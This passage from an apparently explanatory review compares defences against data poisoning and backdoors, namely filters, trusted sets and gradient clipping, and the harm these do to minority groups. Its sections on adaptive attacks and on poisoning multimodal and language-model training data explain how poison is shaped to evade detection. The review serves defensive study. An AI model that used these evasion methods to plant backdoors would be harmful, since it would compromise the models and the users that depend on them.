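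Two older methods did far worse on the same data. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean recordings. The attack still worked 99.5% of the time, and accuracy dropped from 86.9% with no defence to 70.8%. Activation clustering removed 24% of the clean data but only 4% of the poison, which is worse than removing recordings at random. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that both methods suit smaller amounts of poison, and the class sizes support this. The training data held 3,577 genuine recordings of "left" and more than 5,000 poisoned ones with that label, so a method that deletes the smaller group would tend to delete the genuine recordings.

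The experiment also suggests that missing poisoned recordings does much more harm than losing data at random. A few dozen poisoned recordings, out of about 5,400, were enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply, while deleting 30% of all recordings at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. A real filter, however, tends to remove unusual examples, so the loss can fall mainly on rare cases and small groups.

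A defender can keep more data by assuming more about the attack. One version of the filter deleted recordings only from the class with the most suspicious labels, on the assumption that an attacker would target one class. Against the original attack, this reduced the loss of clean data from 5.5% to 0.26% and brought accuracy up to that of a perfect filter, but the attack success rate rose to 5%. When the attacker drew the poison from a smaller class, the filter deleted recordings from the wrong class and left all the poison in place, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

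Even the full version failed when the clap was louder. It removed only 0.02% of the poison, but still removed 5.8% of the clean data, about the usual amount. The loud clap probably dominated the representations, so the poisoned recordings formed their own clusters, where "left" was the majority label.

### TraceGuard and the range of possible losses

The speech filter was tested on variations of one attack, whereas Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested a filter for captioned images and similar data against 19 attacks. They argue that each poisoned example may look normal, but the examples must have something in common because the attack works only if they push the model in the same direction. TraceGuard looks for phrases that recur across otherwise different images, and for examples whose images resemble one group while their captions resemble another. It ranks the data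 in five ways, looks for examples near the top of several rankings, and sets the number to remove based on the data.

On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data, while the best of three rival filters removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. TraceGuard's clean-data losses ranged from zero in three tests to 16.2% on a collection that mixed everyday photographs with chest X-rays. The score for clean performance rose slightly after filtering, but it was based only on whether the model gave a non-empty answer free of the attacker's content, so a loss of medical knowledge would hardly have affected it.

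Some rival defences reduced attacks about as much as TraceGuard but lost far more clean performance. Against an attack called MM-Poison, TraceGuard and RoCLIP each reduced the attack measure by about 20 points, but clean performance fell by 0.5 points with TraceGuard and by 59.0 with RoCLIP. Against VL-Trojan, TraceGuard and RobustIT each reduced attack success by about 96 points, but clean performance fell by 1.2 points with TraceGuard and by 92.4 with RobustIT. RoCLIP and RobustIT change the training process and don't remove data, so their losses don't come from filtering. Filters can also cause large losses. One that removes images with poorly matching captions lost 28.1 points against an attack called TokenSwap. The results for that attack are unstable, though, as TraceGuard lost 9.7 points in the main comparison and gained 38.9 in a separate experiment.

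TraceGuard's largest losses in clean performance were 18.8 points after it filtered out an attack called Shadowcast and 14.2 points after it filtered out another called MP-Nav. False positives cannot explain these losses. When Li and colleagues repeated the training with only the detected poison removed and every clean example kept, performance was 69.7% in both cases, compared with about 72% and 74.5% with the ordinary filter. Apparently the model had also learned something useful from the poisoned examples, which it would have lost even with a filter that made no mistakes.

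A high detection rate does not guarantee protection. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, yet attack success rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing all the poison in a separate test cut attack success to 1.6%, which shows that the examples TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

On unpoisoned data, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source datasets and 20% of those in a mixture of four sources. One of the four, a set of captioned web images called CC3M, lost 5% of its images when filtered alone and 41% when filtered as part of the mixture. Whether TraceGuard removes an example can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. This is a difficulty for developers who want to combine data from several hospitals or countries.

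The results also depended on which network encoded the images and captions. Replacing it with a closely related one reduced detection of one attack from 100% to 1%. Another replacement left detection of Shadowcast at 100% but raised the false positive rate from 7% to 50%. A developer cannot be sure in advance which network will work, because that depends on the attack. The largest collection in these tests had about 600,000 examples, far fewer than the datasets used to train models on web data.

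### What a trusted set changes

All these filters rely on assumptions about what poisoned data looks like. A trusted set, a small body of data that someone has checked, gives the defender a more reliable basis for comparison. Its usefulness depends on its size, its purity and the work needed to check it.

Defences differ widely in how much clean data they need. Han and colleagues list some that need 100 or 1,000 clean examples and one, De-Pois, that by default needs 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. When De-Pois has only 0.5%, its detection accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7.

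Guaranteeing that a trusted set is free of poison is harder than making it large enough. Han and colleagues cite tests in which five such defences failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one of them perform worse than random guessing. Human inspection is a weak safeguard against clean-label attacks, which alter images but keep their labels. Professional annotators missed more than 86% of this kind of poison. Suppose that 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors miss 86% of it. A random set of 100 images that have passed inspection then has about a 58% chance of containing poison. The chance is about 16% for 20 images and nearly 100% for 1,000. A larger trusted set therefore takes more work to check and is less likely to be free of poison.

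SAGE, the method Han and colleagues propose, filters training data using a very small set of checked images, including some known to be poisoned. For CIFAR-10 it needs 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two that experts have confirmed as poisoned. The defender first trains a network on a different collection of images to place similar images close together. SAGE then compares every training image with the 22 checked ones and takes a vote in which the most similar count most. It removes an image if the poisoned examples account for at least half of the weighted vote.

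The team tested SAGE on the same proportions as the worked example, 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Against three clean-label attacks on single targets, it caught at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed between about 270 and 510 clean images. That is a false positive rate of 1% or less, compared with 5% in the example. The attack success rate never exceeded 5%.

SAGE lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 5.1 points. The losses were 2.0 points or less when the team adapted an existing network, and between 4.6 and 5.1 when it trained a network from scratch against an attack called Gradient Matching. These are the results for one of the from-scratch tests:

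| Defence | Images removed | Poison among them | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN removes images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) introduced EPIC, which drops examples whose effect on the model's parameters is unlike that of any other example. SAGE and EPIC stopped the attack equally often, but EPIC discarded 40% of the data.

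The Deep k-NN row casts doubt on the five-point loss. Deep k-NN deleted less than 0.5% of the images, including 39 of the 500 poisoned ones, yet accuracy fell by almost five points and attack success by 85 points. Such a small deletion is unlikely to explain either change. The team may have trained the defended and undefended models under different conditions, in which case the table overstates both the protection and the accuracy loss.

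Han and colleagues' backdoor tests are easier to interpret because they used one fixed training procedure. SAGE reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points against one backdoor and by at most 0.5 against three others, but attacks still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time, down from about 90%. A competing method, FLARE, reduced attack success to between 5% and 10%, but accuracy fell to around 50%.

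The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when the clean examples were drawn equally from every class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when the same number were chosen at random, probably because some classes then had few or no clean examples. A developer with a limited budget for checking data should therefore spread those checks across all the kinds of input that the model will receive.

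SAGE needs 22 examples, and someone has to find the two that are poisoned. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who recognises every poisoned image would need to check about 200 random images on average to find two, and one who misses 86% of them would need to check about 1,400. An organisation may already have confirmed examples from investigating an attack, but one that only fears an attack would have to do this search. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned, and they warn that SAGE may do worse on medical images, which differ from the everyday pictures used to train its network.

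*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) provides earlier evidence that a trusted set can keep losses low. Its main defence repairs a model after training, without changing the dataset. It copies the suspect model and retrains the copy on trusted images. This pushes the copy's internal representations away from the original's, while keeping its parameters close to the original's and its answers on trusted images correct. Behaviour that the trusted images don't exercise, including the backdoor, tends to disappear.

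Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped the repair if accuracy fell by more than two points, and counted it as a success if no more than 5% of attacks still worked. With trusted images equal to 1% of the training data, the method repaired models affected by all six attacks they tested on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, it needed 2.5%. Successful repairs therefore lost no more than two points of accuracy, but this limit does not show the typical loss. Competing methods often failed to repair models within the same limit.

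This is still the best reason to think that protection can preserve most of a model's accuracy, and SAGE's smaller losses also support this. But the repair took a lot of labour, since 2.5% of ImageNet is about 31,000 images, which would take more than 500 hours to check at a minute each. The result also did not carry over to CLIP, a larger model that links images and text. With trusted images equal to 1% of the data, fully repairing CLIP lowered accuracy by up to eight points for many attacks. An attack designed to resist the repair still worked at least 35% of the time, even when the defender had twice as much trusted data as the ImageNet repairs had needed.

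### Attackers who know about the filter

Most of the favourable results above come from attacks that took no account of the defence. Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of every class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but their new ones did. With only 3% poison, the new attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

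The attacks exploited two weaknesses. Filters that compare an example with its neighbours work well against isolated errors, but an attacker can coordinate the poison so that each poisoned example makes the others look normal. Filters that measure distance from a class centre are harder to evade this way, because a little poison barely moves the centre. But they accept anything within the permitted distance, so an attacker can look for the most harmful examples within it. Yang and colleagues argue that any filter that relies on poison lying far from clean data is easy to defeat with poison designed to lie close to that data.

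Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and who was attacking simple linear classifiers. Two image datasets they also studied were less vulnerable. Their results therefore show what a well-informed attacker can do to some systems, but are weak evidence of how often a real attacker would succeed.

Hiding poison from a filter can also weaken the attack. Li and colleagues altered the images and captions in one attack until TraceGuard caught only 1% of the poison, but even without a defence, the attack's success rate fell from 87% to 8%. Hiding the poison in a different attack did not weaken it. After some rewording, TraceGuard's detection rate fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%, although results varied widely between training runs. The filter also removed 9.9%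 of the clean data, up from 5.3%.

If an attacker makes poisoned data resemble clean data, a defender can respond by tightening the threshold, but the filter then removes much more clean data. In the worked example, the average scores of clean and poisoned images were about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Suppose an adaptive attack reduces the gap to two standard deviations. At the original threshold, the filter still removes 2,475 clean images but catches only 319 of the 500 poisoned ones. To catch 475 again, it would have to remove about 17,900 clean images, or 36% of the clean data.

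Tightening the filter limits what an attacker can do, because any poison that survives must lie closer to the clean data. Poison there often does less harm, as the calculations for the mean showed. But the extra deletions affect every user of the model, including those whom no attacker would have targeted. An attacker could also exploit these deletions by placing poison so that the filter removes particularly valuable clean examples. Koh and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

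## Why filters remove rare cases and minority groups

The clean examples that a filter deletes tend to be unusual, and an example can be unusual just because it shows a kind of person or situation that seldom appears in the data. Blond men, for example, are rare in CelebA, a collection of face photographs that researchers often use to train models to recognise blond hair. About 14% of its 162,770 training photographs show blond women and only 0.9% show blond men, so women make up 94% of the blond class.

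A model trained on these photographs learns to associate blond hair with other features common among women. It therefore places a photograph of a blond man far from the centre of the blond class and close to photographs of men with darker hair. The photograph also has a high loss, which means that the model's answer fits the label badly. If an attacker adds a trigger to a photograph of a dark-haired man and labels it "blond", that photograph also lies far from the centre of the blond class, has dark-haired men as neighbours and has a high loss. Both kinds of photograph are also rare, so a filter that looks for small clusters may pick out either.

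### Why a model has to memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, for many kinds of data, deleting even a few unusual examples is harmful, although a model is supposed to learn general patterns. A class of photographs such as "bird" is a mixture of subpopulations, for example different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. Even a large dataset will contain only one example of many of the rare ones.

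If a model cannot work out an example's label from the rest of the data, it has to memorise the label. Feldman measures memorisation by taking the probability that the model labels an example correctly after training on it and subtracting the probability that it does so after training without it. If these probabilities are 95% and 20%, the difference is 0.75, and the model has largely memorised the label.

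Memorising a rare example helps only if its subpopulation will turn up again. The learner cannot tell this from a single example, so it does best by memorising all such examples, including some that are worthless. Mislabelled examples cause the same difficulty. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, describes them as statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations.

Feldman calculates how much a model's error rises when it fails to fit rare examples. The calculation uses 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and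 a model that ignores these single examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher. A filter that deletes them has the same effect, because the model can't memorise examples that aren't in its training data.

These figures assume that the other examples reveal nothing about the missing label, which is too pessimistic when a model has already learned useful features elsewhere. Experiments have nevertheless supported the general prediction. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found many memorised examples in standard image datasets, some mislabelled and others correct but atypical. Removing them lowered accuracy significantly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports supporting evidence from text, but states that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

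### What EPIC deletes

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether EPIC, the filter that drops examples with an unusual effect on the model's parameters, removes minorities along with poison. One training set was a random tenth of CelebA's, containing roughly 150 blond men. The other came from Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. Water birds on land make up about 1% of its 4,795 training images.

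The team used three attacks on Waterbirds. The first was a backdoor that used false labels and was triggered by a white square. The second added mislabelled examples to harm a particular group. The third was Gradient Matching, a clean-label attack on five chosen test images. The team used only the backdoor on CelebA. The poison fraction was 2% for the second attack and 1% for the others.

EPIC removed poisoned images and images from the smallest group at similar rates, and eventually deleted most of both. It removed far fewer images from the large groups. To measure the harm, the team compared ordinary EPIC with an altered version that never deleted images from under-represented groups.

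| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy, minorities spared | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary EPIC | Overall accuracy, minorities spared | Overall accuracy, ordinary EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on a group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, Gradient Matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

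On CelebA, accuracy for the minority group, blond men, fell 14.3 points while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%. Blond men are so few that a loss of this size lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Sparing the minority did not noticeably weaken the defence. Both versions kept attack success at 0.3% or less, except against Gradient Matching, where it was 13.3% for both.

The CelebA result is the most convincing of the four. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the gaps on Waterbirds are small compared with the variation between runs. But the CelebA gap shrank when Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used more of the dataset, from 9.2 points with a fifth of the photographs to 3.9 with half and 2.3 with all of them. The 2.3-point gap is well within the variation between runs, although they call the gap persistent. It narrowed mainly because the version that spared minorities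 did worse on more data, falling to 45.9%.

The comparison also does not show how much accuracy a minority loses when a developer starts using EPIC. The altered version still deletes images from the large groups, which increases the minority's share of the remaining data. It may therefore serve the minority better than no filter. In a separate test on the whole of CelebA, with a different attack, ordinary training without a filter gave a worst-group accuracy between 41% and 47%. Ordinary EPIC gave 43.6% on the same photographs. The training settings may not match exactly, but much of the minority's poor accuracy seems to occur even without a filter.

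Han and colleagues tested EPIC in 2026 on another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. They did not measure accuracy by group, but their results raise doubts about how well EPIC detects poison. It deleted 40% of the images but only 35% of the poison, so deleting the same number of images at random would have removed slightly more poison. Attack success stayed at 30%, and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%.

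### A method that helps minorities also helps attackers

The same confusion causes problems for methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy. Developers often lack group labels for their examples, because collecting them is expensive or intrudes on privacy. Just Train Twice (JTT) therefore trains a deliberately limited model and assumes that the training examples this model gets wrong belong to neglected groups. It then repeats those examples many times in the data for a second model. In one CelebA test, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 45% to 78%.

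When the data contained a backdoor, JTT selected 96.7% of the blond men for repetition, but also 99.9% of the poisoned photographs. It selected only 9.8% of the majority. Since it repeated each selected photograph 50 times, these figures imply that the poison fraction rose from 1% to about 7.5%. The attack then succeeded 97.7% of the time. When the researchers stopped JTT from repeating the poison but changed nothing else, the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time. Worst-group accuracy was about 79% in both cases.

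The effect varied with the attack and the data. On Waterbirds, repeating the poison raised the backdoor's success from 0.5% to 20.4%. GEORGE, a method that finds neglected groups by clustering, had a similar effect there. The increase was small for Gradient Matching, from 5.6% to 8.6% in the larger of two tests. The attacker in the main experiments knew which groups were easiest to learn and took photographs from them, but an attacker who chose photographs from a class without regard to group still succeeded at least 90% of the time on CelebA.

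Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then tried to combine the two methods on Waterbirds. EPIC first flagged suspicious images, and JTT repeated only the hard examples that EPIC had not flagged. The longer EPIC ran, the more images it flagged.

| When EPIC stopped | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% | 86.7% |
| After 3 rounds of training | 76.5% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
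| After 5 rounds | 73.4% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| After 7 rounds | 42.3% | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| Perfect detection of poison | 81.4% | 0.5% | 91.0% |

The attack success rate fell below 1% only when the minority lost more than 35 points. Overall accuracy was highest in that case, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen the worst option for the minority. Stopping after five rounds was a reasonable compromise, since it removed about two-thirds of the attack's success with a loss of 4.6 points. The last row shows that robustness and fairness don't conflict in principle on this dataset, but it is difficult to tell poisoned examples from minority examples.

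### What the impossibility theorem proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, no loss threshold can select a minority group without selecting poison. Their theorem covers data with two classes, such as blond and not blond, and one other attribute with two values, such as male and female, which makes four groups. The attacker flips the labels of examples from the group that is easiest for the model.

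Suppose the model gives dark-haired men an average probability of 95% for "not blond". It then gives them 5% for "blond", the label on the poisoned copies. If it gives blond men 30% for "blond", their correct label, the poison has the lower probability and therefore the higher loss. For the poison to have a higher loss than every clean group, the model's average probability for the wrong label in each clean group must be lower than its average probability for the correct label in the easiest group. The theorem assumes this, on the grounds that an attacker can add only a few examples.

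Averages are not enough, because individual examples vary. The theorem therefore also assumes that the probabilities for clean and poisoned examples are independent and have the same standard deviation, σ. If their averages are μ_c and μ_p, a clean example has a lower loss than a poisoned one with probability greater than 1 − ε whenever

σ ≤ ½(μ_c − μ_p) × √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1).

With averages of 30% and 5%, a 90% guarantee requires a standard deviation of at most about three percentage points. A real minority probably varies much more, since the model will recognise some blond men easily and others not at all, so the theorem would guarantee much less.

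The theorem's conclusion is also narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. A method such as JTT selects every example above some level of difficulty, and any threshold low enough to include the minority will also include the poison. A filter, by contrast, tries to remove the poison. If poison has a higher loss than any clean group, a filter could delete it first and stop before reaching the minority, but only if the defender knew how much poison there was, which defenders usually don't. The theorem does not cover clean-label attacks, scores that use information other than loss, or defenders who have trusted examples.

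### Poison aimed at a single group

An attacker may also want to harm a minority directly. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, took examples resembling a chosen group, gave them the wrong label and added them to the training data. On UCI Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, they added two mislabelled records for every genuine one from Black women who had finished high school. Accuracy for that group fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On a dataset of faces, 29 mislabelled images lowered accuracy for one group by 50 percentage points.

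Their impossibility theorem builds on Feldman's model of subpopulations and covers learners that label each subpopulation using only the examples in it. If a dataset has *n* examples from *k* subpopulations, the smallest has at most *n*/*k* of them. An attacker can add the same number with the opposite label, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing between the two labels. By the theorem, an attack of at most *n*/*k* examples makes every such learner less than 50% likely to return the model it would have returned without the poisoning. With 50,000 examples and 100 subpopulations, 500 poisoned examples are enough, and fewer are needed if the smallest group has fewer than 500.

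This description fits nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models exactly, but neural networks only roughly. In the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many poisoned examples as genuine ones. The result applies only to defences that work without human input. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a carefully labelled validation set could reveal such attacks if the defender knows which groups to include.

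Existing filters gave uneven protection. TRIM repeatedly trains a model and deletes the examples with the highest loss. It was given the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know. On the dataset of faces, it eliminated a 48-point drop in accuracy for one group, but for another the drop grew from 24 to 26 points. A filter can also make matters worse. In a small constructed case, a group had 20 genuine examples and 30 poisoned ones, so the model learned the attacker's label. TRIM then deleted genuine examples because they had the higher loss.

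Activation clustering, which treats the smaller of two groups in each class as poison, found every poisoned face in one test. It also deleted about a quarter of the training data, and the loss for the group the attacker had targeted fell only from 22 points to 19. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poison in the same test, and that group's loss grew to 29 points.

### How many defences have this problem

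EPIC is only one filter, and few researchers have measured how others affect particular groups. Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) evaluated several defences in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, using a new measure of harm to subpopulations. Many of the defences made models more robust but less fair. The team recommends including the measure in standard evaluations, but most filter experiments published since then report only overall accuracy.

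More recent evidence concerns imbalanced classes, which are easier to study because every example already has a class label. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 existing poison-detection methods on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class was two or 100 times the size of the smallest. The attacker relabelled images from small classes as members of the largest. As the imbalance grew, one method's detection rate against a simple backdoor fell from 75% to zero, and the rate for spectral signatures fell from 56% to 30%. A few methods did much better, including one whose rate fell only from 95% to 85%. On a simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the SCALE-UP method still caught all the poison at an imbalance of 100 to one, but it also flagged 84% of the clean images.

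According to Lin and colleagues, the methods fail because they rely on statistics for whole classes, which are unreliable when a class has few examples. Medical data can be more imbalanced than any of the data in these tests, with over a thousand healthy cases for every case of cancer.

### Possible remedies

A filter can avoid the problem by scoring each example on its own instead of comparing it with its class. RPP, which Lin and colleagues propose, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's answer changes. The answer usually changes less for an image with a backdoor trigger than for a clean one. RPP needs a small set of clean images, 100 in these tests, to determine how much change is normal. It caught at least as much of the simple backdoor at 100 to one as at two to one, but for other attacks its detection rate fell to between 52% and 80%. In theory, its false positive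 rate should be no more than about 6% if the clean set resembles the data being inspected. The measured rates ranged from 3% to 25%, and an overall rate does not show which classes the deleted images came from.

Other defences start from the opposite assumption, that poison is easy to learn. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) finds that models usually learn a backdoor more easily than clean data, so most of the examples with the lowest loss are poisoned. Some clean examples have a similarly low loss, but these are presumably typical ones whose removal does little harm. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect such defences to be safe for minorities but ineffective when an attacker adds only a few examples, because the poison is then hard to learn. Tests by Lin and colleagues give this doubt some support. Anti-backdoor learning, a defence of this type, caught 24% of the simple backdoor at an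 imbalance of two to one and none at 100 to one.

The way a filter scores examples may also affect which ones it removes. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that shrink a dataset to save computation and, like filters, must choose which examples to discard. Across ten benchmarks, scores based on the model's internal representation of an example were less likely to worsen bias than scores based on how the model learned the example over time. The data contained no deliberate poison, so this is only weak evidence about poisoning filters. *GradSentry* (2026), a filter for the data used to adapt language models, kept most of the examples in unpoisoned datasets and did not aggressively remove unusual ones. However, this was measured as the share of all examples kept, so a small group could still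 have lost many of its examples.

A trusted set that represents every group is more promising, because it gives the filter genuine minority examples for comparison. Han and colleagues found that a set balanced between classes led to far fewer wrong deletions than a random one. It also needed only two confirmed poisoned images to catch most of the poison, compared with about five for a random set. But a set that is balanced between classes may not be balanced between groups. If a developer picks 100 CelebA photographs at random, there is a 40% chance that none shows a blond man. The developer would need about 1,100 photographs on average to find ten blond men, and someone would then have to confirm that all ten are free of poison. The developer also has to know in advance that blond men are a group that needs protection.

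Group labels for the whole training set would let a filter compare blond men with one another, or limit how many it deletes from any group. These labels alone would not have solved the problem in the CelebA experiment. The poisoned photographs showed men and were labelled "blond", so they would have been grouped with the real blond men, whom they slightly outnumbered. A limit on deletions from that group would have protected the poison too. The version of EPIC that spared minorities avoided this only because the researchers knew which photographs they had poisoned. A real defender would need checked examples from within the group as well as the labels. Group labels on a separate test set cost less and do not prevent wrong deletions, but they let a developer measure the harm before releasing the model.

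## Limiting how much any example can influence training

A developer who can't tell poisoned examples from rare ones can keep all of them and limit how far any one can move the model. Ordinary training sets no such limit. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, a list of numbers showing how a change in each parameter would affect the model's error on that example. It then averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

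θ_new = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ is the model's parameters, g₁ to g_B are the gradients of the B examples in the batch, and η sets the step size. An example that the model fits badly usually has a large gradient, so a few poisoned examples can dominate the average.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, compared the gradients of poisoned and clean examples on pictures of clothing. Poisoned examples had larger gradients and pulled the model in a different direction. With a backdoor, however, the difference had almost disappeared by the end of training, because the model had learned the trigger and no longer made errors on the poisoned images. A limit on large gradients therefore has most of its effect early in training.

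### Ignoring the examples that fit worst

Loss trimming applies the idea of the trimmed mean to the model's errors. If a batch has nine examples with a loss of 0.2 and one with a loss of 5, that one example supplies 74% of the total loss. A trimmed loss drops it and averages the other nine, while a down-weighted loss might multiply it by 0.1, which reduces its share to 22%. The software can repeat the choice at every training step, so an example it ignores early on can count later if the model comes to fit it better.

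TRIM, whose results on the dataset of faces were uneven, works by limiting how much any example can influence training. Hong and colleagues say that such methods scale poorly because they have to analyse the training examples repeatedly. In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* (2021), Oprea and Jagielski warn that these methods, like filters, can also damage the model wherever training examples are scarce.

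Trimming also fails against backdoors that a model learns quickly, which anti-backdoor learning (ABL) is designed to catch. ABL picks out the examples with the lowest loss, then trains the model to unlearn them. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested ABL against seven backdoors on CIFAR-10. It cut attack success below 1% for two of them but left it at 88% or more for four others, and clean accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%. The researchers had changed one of ABL's settings, so its designers might have got better results.

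### Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits every example's pull without judging which ones are suspicious. It first shortens, or clips, any gradient longer than a limit C, while keeping its direction. It then adds random noise to the total:

θ_new = θ − η × (clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise) / B, where clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and the noise for each parameter follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC. A larger σ gives more privacy.

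Suppose one poisoned example in a batch of 100 has a gradient of length 50 and the others have gradients of length about 1. Without clipping, the poisoned example shifts the average by 0.5. If clipping limits each gradient to a length of 1, the example can shift the average by no more than 0.01. But a correctly labelled photograph of a rare subject may also have a large gradient, and clipping reduces its influence too.

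The noise usually reduces accuracy more than the clipping does. If σ is 1, the noise changes each parameter's average gradient by about 0.01. In a model with a million parameters, these small changes combine to a total length of 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, whereas the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out, while the useful signal accumulates. Larger batches also help because they reduce the noise in the average gradient.

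*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger-scale test, in which Google trained a language model of one billion parameters with differential privacy from start to finish, using batches of about 518,000 passages of text. The model scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. Some of the gap may be due to VaultGemma's use of the data and training methods of the older Gemma 2. The researchers consider VaultGemma comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. They found no memorised training text in it, which is good for privacy, but by Feldman's argument a model that cannot memorise will also do worse on rare cases.

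### Why the guarantee fades

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee against poisoning. Take two datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that would approve a particular fraudster's loan. A training method is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

P(poisoned data give a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(clean data give a model in S) + δ.

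δ is a small allowance for failure, which can be set to zero for now. When ε is 1, one poisoned example can make a bad outcome at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. To find the limit for ten, imagine replacing ten clean examples one at a time. Each replacement can multiply the probability by 2.7, so the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

If clean data would lead to the bad outcome once in 1,000 training runs, then at ε = 1 one poisoned example can raise its probability from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. With seven poisoned images, or 0.014% of a dataset of 50,000, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. To have any guarantee against 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the dataset, the developer would need an ε below about 0.014.

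The allowance δ also grows. For a group of *k* examples, Oprea and Jagielski's formula multiplies it by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ten examples and an ε of 1, this factor is about 12,800, so a δ of 0.00001 becomes 0.13. A bad outcome that was impossible with clean data could then have a probability of 13%.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove the equivalent result from the attacker's side. They measure how far a model is, on average, from what the attacker wants, and show that *k* poisoned examples cannot reduce this distance below e^(−kε) times its original value. With an ε of 1, the minimum is 37% of the original distance for one example and 0.005% for ten. The attacks they built did less damage than the theorem allows, so an attack may still fail even when the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

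The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. VaultGemma's ε of at most 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not to a whole document or author. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training mixture could repeat a document up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy separately, so for seven copies of a single poisoned sequence, the limit rises to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million.

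### How private training performed against attacks

Hong and colleagues tested whether clipping and noise reduce poisoning even at settings too weak for meaningful privacy. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish dresses from coats and added mislabelled images equal to 40% of the clean data. The attack reduced accuracy by 2.8% of its original value without a defence and by 1.1% with clipping. The drop was larger with both clipping and noise than with clipping alone. Against a stronger attack that used optimised poison, the same clipping limit didn't help, and a tighter one increased the drop in accuracy from 17.8% to 21.7%.

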